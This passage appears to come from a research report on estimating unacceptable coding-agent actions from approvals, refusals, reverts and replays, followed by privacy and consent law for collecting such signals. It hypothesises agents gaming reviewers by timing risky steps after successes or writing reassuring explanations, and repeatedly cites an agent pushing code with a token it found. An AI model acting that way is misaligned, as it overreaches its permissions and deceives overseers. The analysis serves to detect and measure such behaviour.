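An agent could also learn to influence these measures. If approvals bring more reward when the user has scrolled, the agent can increase its reward by writing longer diffs. It might learn when users pay less attention. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. If the difference is real, an agent could get a risky step approved more easily by proposing it just after a success. No published evidence shows that agents have learned this, but a cautious developer could use attention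 data to evaluate an agent and not to reward it.

### Correcting the refusal rate

A developer who knows s and f can estimate how many actions were unacceptable, even if most users click through the prompts. Let θ be the unacceptable share of all actions. The refusal rate in the log, r, combines correct refusals with refusals of acceptable actions:

r = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (r − f)/(s − f)

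Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI models that grade other models. The estimator assumes that s and f are the same for every action in the log.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of prompts, so r is 3%. With s at 13.6%, the answer depends almost entirely on f, which Anthropic has not published:

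| Share of acceptable actions that users refuse (f) | Estimated share of unacceptable actions (θ) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22.1% |
| 1% | 15.9% |
| 2% | 8.6% |
| 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 3.5% | −5.0% |

The approval rate is therefore consistent with any share of unacceptable actions from zero to more than one in five. The estimate is so sensitive because the formula divides by s − f, which is small when users refuse bad actions only slightly more often than good ones. If f is near 2%, the developer would have to know it to within about 0.13 percentage points to estimate θ to within one point. Measuring f that precisely would take roughly 47,000 prompts for actions already known to be acceptable.

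The estimate in the last row is negative, which is impossible for a share of actions. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that this happens whenever the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to correct a model's judgements, sets negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable if they are due to chance, but a negative estimate can also be a sign that f is wrong.

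The value of s is uncertain too. With 1,053 testers, its margin of error is about 2 points, so at f = 2%, θ could be from 7.3% to 10.5%. If real users are always as inattentive as the testers were late in a session, when s was about 5%, the estimate of θ at f = 2% rises to 33%.

The formula works much better with attentive users. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 7 of the 18 actions (38.9%) were overreach. If a developer knew only the overall refusal rate and was wrong about f by one percentage point in either direction, the formula would still give an estimate between 37.7% and 40.0%.

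Even there, s varies widely by type of action. Participants who judged every action refused an unrequested call to the airport 12% of the time and a public post about the user's trip 79% of the time. An agent that makes many calls and few posts would therefore need a different s. These rates are for unauthorised actions, some of which users may have wanted.

Some actions never lead to a refusal. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge of customer transactions that missed most faults. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, so the correction formula could not recover the true fault rate. Developers have the same problem when an agent reads private files without asking permission, because users have no chance to refuse.

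Using the same s and f for two versions of an agent can reverse a comparison. Suppose the old version oversteps in 5% of actions, and users refuse 13.6% of oversteps (s) and 2% of other actions (f), so they refuse 2.58% of its prompts overall. The new version oversteps in 6% of actions, but its explanations are more reassuring, so s falls to 8% while f stays the same. Users now refuse 2.36% of prompts. With the old s and f, the formula gives an overstepping rate of 3.1%, and the developer wrongly concludes that overstepping has fallen by more than a third.

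Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in practice. On biology questions, two AI judges were much better at recognising one model's correct answers than another's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models confidently identified the wrong model as more accurate. Fiedler also shows that the variance of the estimate grows as 1/(s − f)², and recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model before sharing them across models. For an agent, that requires new planted commands and new reviews for each version, which is hard to do every five hours.

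### Reviewing a random sample

A developer can choose actions at random and ask users to inspect them carefully, rather than relying on everyday refusals. The developer can then use the sampling probabilities to work out how many unreviewed actions each reviewed one represents.

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) applied this kind of weighting, which has a long history in statistics, to search engines. People mostly click on the top results because those are the ones they see. In the simplest version of the model, a user clicks on a result only if they examine it and find it relevant, so a missing click doesn't show that the result was irrelevant. The method divides each click by the probability that the user examined that position. If only 20% of users look at the fifth result, each click on it counts as five. The correction works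 only if every relevant result has some chance of being examined and that chance depends only on things the developer can observe.

In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues applied the same idea to film ratings. They started with a complete set of ratings and revealed about 5% of them, making some more likely to be revealed than others, as on a real film service. One set of predictions had a true average error of 0.102 and another had 0.026. A plain average over the visible ratings estimated these errors as 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better. The weighted average gave the correct values for both. This is strong evidence for the method when the probability of revealing each rating is known exactly, as it was here.

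The chance that a user reads a prompt isn't known for ordinary agent logs. Dividing the 3% refusal rate by a 13.6% chance of reading gives 22%. The error-rate formula gives the same result with f = 0, because the simple click model has no mistaken clicks. *Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) gives the bias that results from using a wrong probability. If 10% of users read a prompt and the developer assumes 20%, the corrected number of objections is half what it should be.

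With randomised review, the developer sets the probabilities. The estimate of the unacceptable share is:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

N is the number of actions in the log, and the sum runs over the reviewed ones. For each of these, pᵢ is the probability that the developer selected it, and yᵢ is 1 if the reviewer finds it unacceptable and 0 otherwise. Suppose the developer reviews sensitive actions, such as pushes, ten times as often as routine ones:

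| | Routine actions | Sensitive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the log | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of review | 1% | 10% |
| Reviewed | 90 | 100 |
| Found unacceptable | 2 | 12 |
| Weight of each | 100 | 10 |
| Estimated unacceptable actions | 200 | 120 |

The estimate is 320 out of 10,000, or 3.2%. Without the weights it would be 14 out of 190, or 7.4%, which is higher because the sample contains so many sensitive actions.

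If the developer selects each action independently, the estimated variance is:

(1/N²) Σ yᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ²

In the example, this gives a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% margin of error of about ±2.8 points. The two routine objections account for 95% of the variance because each represents 100 actions. A third routine objection would have raised the estimate to 4.2%. With ten times as many actions and reviews, the margin would shrink to about ±0.9 points. Schnabel and colleagues also describe a version that divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which often reduces the variance but adds a small bias.

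A uniform sample of 190 actions would have had a slightly smaller margin of error, about 2.5 points, but would have included only about two unacceptable sensitive actions instead of 12. A developer who wants to know how agents misuse credentials needs those examples more than a precise overall rate.

Pinterest has used a similar system every day for over a year to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. The system, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), uses a risk score to make suspicious content more likely to enter the sample, while all other content keeps a small chance of selection. The score is never used as a label. Agent developers could likewise use a classifier to choose which actions to sample, without substituting its score for the user's judgment.

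Pinterest's labels come from a language model, with checks by human experts. Asking users takes more human time. At 30 seconds each, 190 reviews take about an hour and a half in total, which is little if it is spread over hundreds of people. Examples of rare actions are much harder to collect. If an agent pushes code with a token it found once in every 10,000 actions, and the developer reviews 10% of pushes, collecting ten examples takes about a million actions.

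Users must also take the reviews seriously, but participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they sometimes skipped review when pressed for time. If mainly annoyed users answer, the selection effect returns, because a user's probability of giving a review is their chance of being asked multiplied by their unknown chance of answering. Reviews should therefore be rare, and paying users for them might help. They also have to show what an ordinary prompt leaves out. If the developer requested reviews of 10% of pushes, about one in ten date-test users would be asked about the push, but they would recognise the problem only if the review showed where the token came from.

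### Treating silence as unlabelled

A developer can also stop counting silence as approval and use positive-unlabelled learning, a group of methods for data in which only one class has labels. In a recommender system, the labelled examples are things people chose, and the unlabelled ones include both things they disliked and things they never noticed. With agents, the labelled examples are instead actions that users objected to, and the unlabelled ones are actions that met with silence, whether they were acceptable or not.

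The simplest version assumes that users object to a fixed share c of unacceptable actions and never to acceptable ones. Then, for an action with features x:

P(objection | x) = c × P(unacceptable | x)

The developer trains a model to predict objections and divides its predictions by c. For example, suppose users object to 80 of 1,000 unrequested library upgrades, and c is 20%, meaning that users object to 20% of unacceptable upgrades. The estimated number of unacceptable upgrades is 80/0.2 = 400, so an estimated 320 of the 920 upgrades that drew no objection were also unacceptable. If c were 40%, the estimated total would be 200.

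The developer can also work out what the acceptable upgrades have in common by subtracting the hidden unacceptable ones. Suppose 60% of the upgrades that users objected to moved to a new major version, compared with 40% of the silent ones. The hidden share of the silent upgrades is h = 320/920, or 34.8%. Among the acceptable upgrades, the share of major versions is then:

(0.40 − 0.348 × 0.60)/(1 − 0.348) = 29%

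*Debiased Pairwise Learning from Positive-Unlabeled Implicit Feedback* (2023) uses the same kind of subtraction to train a recommender system. The calculation is valid only if the upgrades users objected to resemble the unacceptable upgrades they didn't object to.

That is often untrue, because users object mostly to what they can see. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) combines positive-unlabelled learning with inverse-probability weights for this reason, and *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* (2023) reports a successful online A/B test of a method that tackles both problems. An agent developer could use randomised reviews to estimate a separate c for file edits, shell commands and network actions. But if users never see certain actions, c is zero for those actions, and the log alone isn't enough to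 estimate how many they would have refused.

Objections also have to be reliable, but most refused prompts may concern acceptable actions. Written complaints are probably a better starting point, especially if the Qwen Team's fairness field is used to remove those that a judge marks as unfair. The OpenHands rubrics also use unlabelled segments, but they rely on a model's answers instead of an assumed c.

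### Reverts that have not happened yet

Silence after a recent change may also mean that no one has reverted it yet. Statisticians call such a case censored, meaning that observation stopped before the outcome was known. Advertisers have the same problem with clicks and purchases. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that a user who clicks without buying may still buy later or may never buy. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) treats this problem as a mismatch between the labels available for training and the final outcomes.

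One solution is to estimate the chance of a revert separately from its timing. Let π be the share of changes that someone will eventually revert, and F(t) the share of those reverts that arrive within t days. Then:

P(reverted within t days) = π × F(t)

*A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) describes the theory, which comes from the study of deaths and mechanical failures.

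Suppose half of all reverts arrive in the first week, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for fixes, and nobody reverts anything after day 30. If users revert 40 of 1,000 upgrades within seven days, F(7) is 0.5 and π is 8%, so another 40 reverts are still to come. An upgrade that has lasted seven days has this chance of a later revert:

π(1 − F(7))/(1 − πF(7)) = 0.04/0.96 = 4.2%

The developer can give the upgrade a provisional label with a 4.2% chance of being negative, then revise it later.

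This works poorly when the observation period is very short. If only 1% of reverts arrive within an hour, each revert observed in that hour has to represent 100. In a sample of 1,000 upgrades with 80 eventual reverts, the developer would expect to see fewer than one revert in that hour. A system such as Cursor's, which gets feedback within an hour, would need very large samples to learn about late reverts this way.

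*Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) measured the effects of short waiting periods, using about 16 million advertising clicks from the company Criteo. A 12-hour period captured about 45% of the information on whether a click would eventually lead to a conversion, such as a purchase, and a 30-day period captured nearly all of it. At the shortest periods, a model trained on the early labels scored about 2 AUC points lower than one trained on the final labels. Weighting the cases to account for censoring closed only part of the gap.

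The correction assumes that future reverts will take as long as past ones did. A new version of an agent may cause subtler faults that take longer to surface, and an abandoned project may have nobody left to revert anything. Waiting also doesn't reveal faults that users never notice. In the date-test case, the correction would prevent an early positive label for the upgrade, but the push would look more acceptable with each day that passed without a revert.

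### Replaying sessions with a simulated user

Developers can replay a session with a simulated user to estimate how the real user would have responded if the agent had acted differently. SWE-WhatIf, by Kim and colleagues, does this by building an intent model from a recorded session, which lists the outcomes the user wanted, the criteria each had to meet, and the circumstances in which the user asked for it or gave up on it. After each of the agent's turns in the replay, a language model checks the work against these criteria, updates the list and writes the simulated user's next message.

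In one recording, the user wanted a small change to a command-line tool. When a review suggested adding a short hint for the tool's users, the user asked for that too, provided it was simple. The intent model makes the second request conditional on the review suggesting the hint. In a replay where the new agent's review did not suggest one, the simulated user never asked for it.

The researchers tested the system on 89 sessions, 65 from a collection called SWE-Together and 24 from SWE-chat. They replayed each session with two versions of Claude Code. One had instructions to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and the other had instructions to avoid them. A good simulated user should make the second agent's job easier. The researchers scored each replay as:

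share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1)/(simulated user's messages + 1)

If an agent met 80% of the goals with three follow-up messages, and the real user had sent five, the agent would score 0.8 × 6/4 = 1.2.

The agent that avoided the objectionable actions won 52 sessions, lost 23 and tied 14, for a win rate of 66.3% when ties count as half a win. With the scripted simulator from SWE-Together, the win rate was 55.6%, which could easily be due to chance. SWE-WhatIf evidently responds to the difference between the two agents, though the wrong one won in about a quarter of sessions.

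This result provides little evidence about actions that users accepted in silence, because Kim and colleagues chose only sessions with at least one objection and built both sets of instructions from those objections. They assume that a user who did not object to an outcome accepted it, but acknowledge that a dissatisfied user might have said nothing.

Silent acceptance can enter the simulator when a request is broad, because the intent model may infer a criterion from what the agent delivered and the user accepted. If the date-test user had asked the agent to "fix the test and finish up", the model might infer from their silence that finishing up includes pushing the branch. It could then mark down a new agent for not pushing it. The rules limit this risk for code changes by requiring the user's explicit acceptance before a criterion can require a particular approach.

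The simulated user also ignores anything if the recording has no relevant reaction to it. Even if the push never becomes a criterion, the simulated user will not object when a new agent pushes with a token it found. A thousand replays would then all run without an objection because one person did not notice what the original agent did.

Making the simulated user more attentive doesn't help. It already reads every tool call and result, which many real users don't, but it lacks the information to predict that this user would have minded the push. It may therefore be stricter than the real person about known complaints and still miss the person's other objections. An agent trained against it would learn to avoid the complaints in the recording, but nothing would train it to stop using the token.

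A developer could reduce the problem by asking the recorded users about a random sample of the outcomes they silently accepted and marking the rest as unknown. In the existing user study, 16 people read replays of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. They judged only the messages the simulation sent, so the study doesn't check for cases where it sent no message but they would have objected.

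## Privacy and consent in collecting the signals

Reviewing a random sample or replaying a session requires far more information than the approval label contains. In the date-test case, "accepted" is a single bit, but a developer judging whether the push was acceptable needs the user's request, the command and the origin of the access token. The user may not want a stranger to read any of these.

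### The context a label needs

Each extra piece of context makes the label more useful and exposes something else:

| What the developer records | What it shows about the push | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "Accepted" | The user allowed an action | Very little |
| The command | The agent pushed a branch | Server addresses, names of unreleased products |
| The user's request | Nobody asked for a push | Business plans, remarks about colleagues |
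| Files the agent read earlier | The token came from a configuration file | Passwords, customer records, private code |
| The user's later changes | The user reverted the upgrade but not the push | The user's working hours and mistakes |

With only the first row, a model could learn that users accept most actions, but not which ones. A "reverted" label alone doesn't show what the user undid or whether they had asked for it. JetBrains, which makes programming editors, gives a similar reason for collecting detailed data. Its *Product Data Collection FAQ* states that anonymous telemetry shows how people use features but not how AI behaves on real tasks. Claude Code's operational telemetry contains no code or file paths, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, so it is better suited to counting events than to judging them.

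Computer-use agents also collect screenshots. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that when Gemini operates an Android app, its screenshots can include anything visible in the app. A developer may need the image to see which button the agent pressed, but the same image may show a message from the user's friend.

### What the companies' terms allow

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on interaction data from individual Copilot plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) unless the user opts out. GitHub lists "outputs accepted or modified by you" among the data it may use, along with prompts, code around the cursor, file names, navigation patterns and ratings.

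GitHub excludes Business and Enterprise plans and enterprise-owned repositories from training. It also promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code in storage. But if someone uses Copilot in a private repository, the code that Copilot processes counts as interaction data, and GitHub may train on it.

GitHub mainly argues that data from real use improves the models. It built the first ones from public code and hand-crafted samples, then added data from Microsoft employees. Acceptance rates then rose in several programming languages. GitHub expects data from a wider range of users to improve the models further, including by making their code more secure. It gives no figures, and a higher acceptance rate is weak evidence of security when users accept so much code without reading it.

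According to heise's *Only with opt-out*, users complained that GitHub's opt-out from data collection covers a whole account and not individual repositories. A programmer who opts out to protect one client's confidential code must therefore withdraw their open-source work too. Other users wanted a discount because their data improves a product that GitHub sells. In its announcement, GitHub partly addresses these complaints by promising that people who opt out keep all their AI features.

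The other companies' terms differ in their defaults and in how clearly they describe behavioural data. The main pages for coding tools are Anthropic's, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* and OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. Google has separate terms for its Antigravity editor.

| Product | When the company trains on individual accounts | Stated retention | Business accounts | Behaviour named |
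|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Unless the user opts out | None in the announcement | Excluded | Accepted and modified outputs, navigation |
| Claude Code | When the user's training setting is on | 5 years if on, 30 days if off | Excluded unless they opt in | None separately |
| Cursor | When Privacy Mode is off | None for training data | Privacy Mode is on by default for teams | "Editor actions" |
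| OpenAI Codex | Unless the user opts out | None on its training pages | Excluded by default | None separately, but screenshots count as content |
| Gemini Apps | When "Keep activity" is on | 18 months by default, up to 3 years for reviewed chats | Other terms may apply | Interaction logs, steps taken |
| Antigravity | Unless the user changes a setting | Until the user requests deletion | Other terms apply | "Interaction data" |

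"Editor actions" could easily include accepting or undoing an edit, though Cursor does not define the phrase. Under these terms, Cursor can train Composer on live usage only from people who have turned Privacy Mode off. Anthropic and OpenAI do not list approvals or interruptions, so a user would have to infer that a "coding session" or "content" includes them.

A single opt-out may not cover all of a user's data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Codex has a separate control for training on full environments, which the ordinary ChatGPT opt-out does not change. JetBrains users have to opt out separately on each computer.

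Antigravity's telemetry setting has caused confusion. In February 2026, Allen2030 (2026) complained on Google's forum, in *Urgent*, that the terms promised a choice about machine learning but the editor offered only "Enable Telemetry". A reply explained that turning this off stops the collection of interactions used to improve the service. Another user pointed out that the documentation describes only what happens when the setting is on. The question has affected more people since 18 June, when Google closed its older coding assistant to individual users and directed them to Antigravity, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*.

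### European data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. A log linked to a user's account is therefore personal data, even if the code in it is not. A company needs a legal basis to use such data, and consent is one of the six that the GDPR allows.

GitHub relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis for developing AI with data from users in the European Economic Area and the UK, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*. Google relies on the same basis to improve its machine learning, but asks for consent before using audio and recordings from Gemini Live, its voice and video feature.

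To rely on legitimate interest, a company must show that it has a specific and lawful interest, that the processing is necessary for that interest, and that the person's rights do not override it (European Law Blog, *A Tempting Shortcut*, 2026). Teaching an agent not to overstep is a specific interest. Necessity is harder to show, because the company might learn enough from paid testers or from short excerpts of transcripts. It would also have to justify keeping whole transcripts for years, because half of the fixes to agents' merged code arrive within a week.

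Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Compatibility depends on factors such as the link between the purposes, the setting in which the company collected the data, the data's sensitivity and the consequences for the person. A company that keeps a transcript so that the user can resume a session cannot assume that it may also use the transcript for training.

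Users also have rights to object and to have data erased. When a company relies on legitimate interest, a user can object for reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. GitHub's opt-out requires no reason, but it only stops future collection. Users have to ask GitHub to delete earlier data.

Deleting a log does not remove what a model has learned from it. JetBrains says it may keep using a model after deleting the data behind it. In *Updates to our consumer terms*, Anthropic promises only that it will not use a deleted conversation in future training. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity, because it has disconnected those chats from the account.

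In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interest can be the legal basis for training an AI model, but only after a case-by-case assessment. The Board considers a model anonymous only if the chance of obtaining the personal data it was trained on is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators may be able to order the company to erase the model as well as the data.

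The EU may soon make legitimate interest easier to use. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws, would add an article stating that companies may develop AI on this basis. Member states' governments in the Council moved the provision into a non-binding recital in May 2026, restored it in September and agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin only once the European Parliament has a position. The Omnibus's changes to the AI Act passed separately in June, but the GDPR rules described above still applied in early November.

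Opinions differ on how much the new article would change. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), the privacy group noyb reads it as a presumption that AI companies' interests override those of individuals. European Law Blog, which analysed the draft of 2 October, finds that the three-part test would remain but that legislators would settle part of it in advance. European Law Blog's reading fits the proposed wording better. GitHub and Google already rely on legitimate interest, so the article would mainly strengthen their position in a dispute.

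The Council would also clarify when data without names is still personal. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same data may be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. This might help a research group that receives transcripts without account names, but file paths and commits often contain the programmer's name, so removing account names is rarely enough to prevent identification.

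### Enforcement in the United States

US cases have mostly depended on whether a company misled people or treated them unfairly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this standard, and it has sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app that had misled users about facial recognition, required the company to delete the algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

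In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings after parents had asked it to delete them. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to stop using such recordings to improve its products. A coding-tool company that trained on the sessions of users who had opted out would face a similar accusation. Cursor would find it especially hard to undo such a mistake, because each of its frequent model updates builds on the last.

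FTC staff also warned in 2024 that quietly changing terms to allow AI training on data a company already holds could be unfair or deceptive. GitHub announced its change beforehand, applied it to data from 24 April onwards and preserved earlier opt-outs. That makes the change easier to defend than a retroactive one, although users who missed the announcement still contribute by default.

### When an employer owns the code

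An employee's session raises two questions of permission, which have to be settled separately. The employer decides who may see the code, while the record of what the employee approved, refused and overlooked is personal data about the employee.

The usual exclusion of business accounts protects an employer only if staff use those accounts. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* therefore allows staff to use personal Copilot plans on the university's code only with AI training turned off and prior written approval. GitHub also excludes enterprise-owned repositories, but it may not recognise code that an employee has copied into a personal project.

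The reverse problem arises when the employer agrees and the employee does not. JetBrains lets people with company licences share detailed code data only if an administrator allows it, and employees cannot withdraw once the company has opted in for them. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board doubts that employees can usually consent freely, because refusing an employer may have consequences. A company in Europe would normally need a legal basis other than consent and would have to tell employees what it collects.

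The signals can also reveal how well someone works. A log that shows whether an agent overstepped also shows which employees approve commands without reading them. Cursor's *Privacy and data* lists audit logs and tracking of AI-written code among its enterprise features. Employees who expect a manager to read such records may refuse more permission prompts or make fewer frank complaints, so the labels would partly reflect how they want to appear.

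### People who never agreed

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a restaurant booking, and the agent takes a screenshot that includes a friend's message about starting chemotherapy. The user may have left the training setting on, but the friend hasn't agreed to anything and probably doesn't know the screenshot exists.

According to Google's notice, trained reviewers look at these screenshots, and Google uses them to improve its services if Keep activity is on. Google does not use screens shared in Gemini Live for improvement by default, although they can show the same message. OpenAI's training controls also cover screenshots from Computer Use. The user controls the setting at both companies, and the friend has no access to it.

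Under the GDPR, a company that gets the friend's data from someone else must normally tell the friend, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The friend can object to the company using the data, but only if they know about it. Health information has special protection, so a company generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception to use it. According to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the Council supports a new exception for sensitive data in AI development, with added safeguards.

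Google asks users to get permission before recording other people. That is reasonable for a planned video call, but users can't ask everyone whose message might appear on screen while an agent works. A developer could crop each screenshot to the button that the agent pressed and discard the rest. This would protect the people who sent those messages, but a cropped "Send" button doesn't show who the agent's message was for, and the user may have objected to that recipient.

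### Technical protections and their costs

**Redaction** removes sensitive details before anyone uses the transcript. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues run Microsoft's Presidio, which detects names, email addresses and telephone numbers in users' prompts and agents' replies. They then use TruffleHog to remove credentials such as access tokens. They do not collect images.

Each step can remove evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a user sends a screenshot to report that a feature is still broken, and without the image a reader can't see what was wrong. If the software replaces every credential with the same placeholder, a push with the user's own token looks identical to a push with one the agent found. Numbered placeholders would preserve the difference without revealing either token.

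Redaction also misses some secrets. When Claude Code users agree to share a transcript after a satisfaction survey, Anthropic removes known patterns of keys and tokens but uploads source code and file contents unchanged. Redaction would miss a password such as "bluebicycle" because it fits no known pattern. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for up to six months and does not use them for training.

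**Aggregate analysis** lets a developer study sessions without employees reading them. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a language model to extract features from each conversation, such as the user's task. It then groups similar conversations and writes a summary of each group, leaving out private details. Clio drops groups that are too small, and analysts see only the remaining summaries. In a test on synthetic conversations, it recovered the correct topics about 94% of the time.

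Group summaries help explain why people interrupt an agent, but they don't provide labels for individual actions. They can also omit rare behaviour. If the minimum group size were 100 users and an agent misused a token it had found in 40 users' sessions, analysts would not see that group. Lowering the minimum to 40 would reveal the problem but make it easier to identify the people involved.

**On-device training** keeps the logs on the user's computer. In federated learning, the most common version, each computer trains a copy of the model on its own data and returns only the new weights. The server then averages them:

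w = Σ (nₖ/n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights from computer k, nₖ is its number of examples, and n is the total. Google has used this method for predictions on phone keyboards. The largest coding models will not fit on a laptop, so a developer would probably have to train a small reward model instead. The developer also can't read the examples to find wrong labels, and the returned weights can still leak information about the training data.

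One advantage of working on the user's computer is that the repository is already there. A program could notice that the date-test user reverted the upgrade two days later, then send the developer the corrected label without the code.

**Differential privacy** limits how much one person's data can affect the result. A training procedure M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of possible results S:

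P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one person's data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Developers usually provide this kind of protection for a language model by limiting how much each example or user can affect the weights and adding random noise.

Differential privacy limits how much any one user's data can change the model, whether that data contains a secret or a valuable objection. If only one user notices and rejects a push the agent made with an access token it had found, that objection must have almost no effect on the model. Thousands of users who dislike long diffs can still have a large combined effect, so differential privacy preserves common preferences much better than rare warnings.

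A simpler version adds noise to each label before it leaves the user's computer. With ε = 1, the computer reports the true label 73% of the time and the opposite label 27% of the time. If users object to 2% of actions, about 28% of the labels the developer receives will be objections. The developer can correct for this with the refusal-rate formula, because the error rates are known exactly. But estimating the 2% to within one percentage point takes about 36,000 labels, compared with about 750 without noise. The noise hides only the label, so any context sent with it needs separate protection.

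### Does agreeing to product improvement cover permission?

A user who lets a company train on their sessions has not also given the agent permission to push their code. This matters when a developer uses past approvals to decide which actions the agent can take without asking.

A person who reads GitHub's list will expect the company to learn which suggestions programmers keep, but may not expect a developer to treat their silence after a command as evidence that other people would permit it. Predicting what this user would allow, and then skipping their permission prompts, goes further because a mistake would affect their own files and accounts.

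One argument for a broad reading is that users benefit if an agent learns when to stop, and would soon tire of one that learned nothing from their refusals. Another is that the terms describe the purpose broadly, usually as improving products and models. In Europe, GitHub and Google do not rely on consent for most of this training, so the legal question is mainly whether the use is necessary and whether people could reasonably expect it.

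The broad reading is more convincing for objections than for approvals. If a developer misreads an objection, the agent asks an unnecessary question, but misreading an approval may lead the agent to take an action the user would have refused. A company that wants to use approvals to reduce prompts should therefore say so plainly, because users can't tell from "improve our services" that their clicks may determine when an agent prompts someone else.

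### Who remains in the data

Privacy choices also change whose preferences an agent learns. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users care strongly about privacy, and 60% of them object when an agent opens a configuration file. Among the other 800, 10% object, so the overall objection rate is 20%. If 70% of the first group and 10% of the second opt out of training, the remaining 780 users have an objection rate of about 14%. An agent trained on their data would underestimate how often users object to it opening these files.

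Excluding business accounts creates a larger gap. A push that may be harmless in a hobby project could break a contract at a bank. If all the labels come from individual accounts, reweighting them cannot recover the bank's preferences. GitHub partly fills the gap with data from Microsoft's employees and plans to add data from its own, but both groups work under the rules of one corporate group. Anthropic lets organisations volunteer data through its Development Partner Program, but those with the strictest secrecy rules are unlikely to volunteer.

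Whose data a company collects depends partly on its default settings and on where it offers a feature. JetBrains turns on detailed collection by default for non-commercial licences but not for other types, so its data probably leans towards students and hobbyists. GitHub, according to heise, excludes students and teachers who use the Pro plan for free. OpenAI initially left the EU, Switzerland and the UK out of Record & Replay, a feature that learns a workflow by watching the user perform it, so users there could not supply demonstrations.

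When people who opt out of training give feedback, their chats can still end up in the data. If they rate a response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Google collects up to the last 24 hours of a user's chats with their feedback, even if the Keep activity setting is off. The data therefore includes these users mainly when they feel strongly enough to click a feedback button, and leaves out their ordinary approvals and reverts.

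Finer controls could reduce this distortion. If GitHub let people opt out one repository at a time, as its critics asked, the programmer with a confidential client could protect that client's code and still contribute labels from open-source work. The data would still lack the programmer's decisions on the client's project, where they had good reason to be careful.
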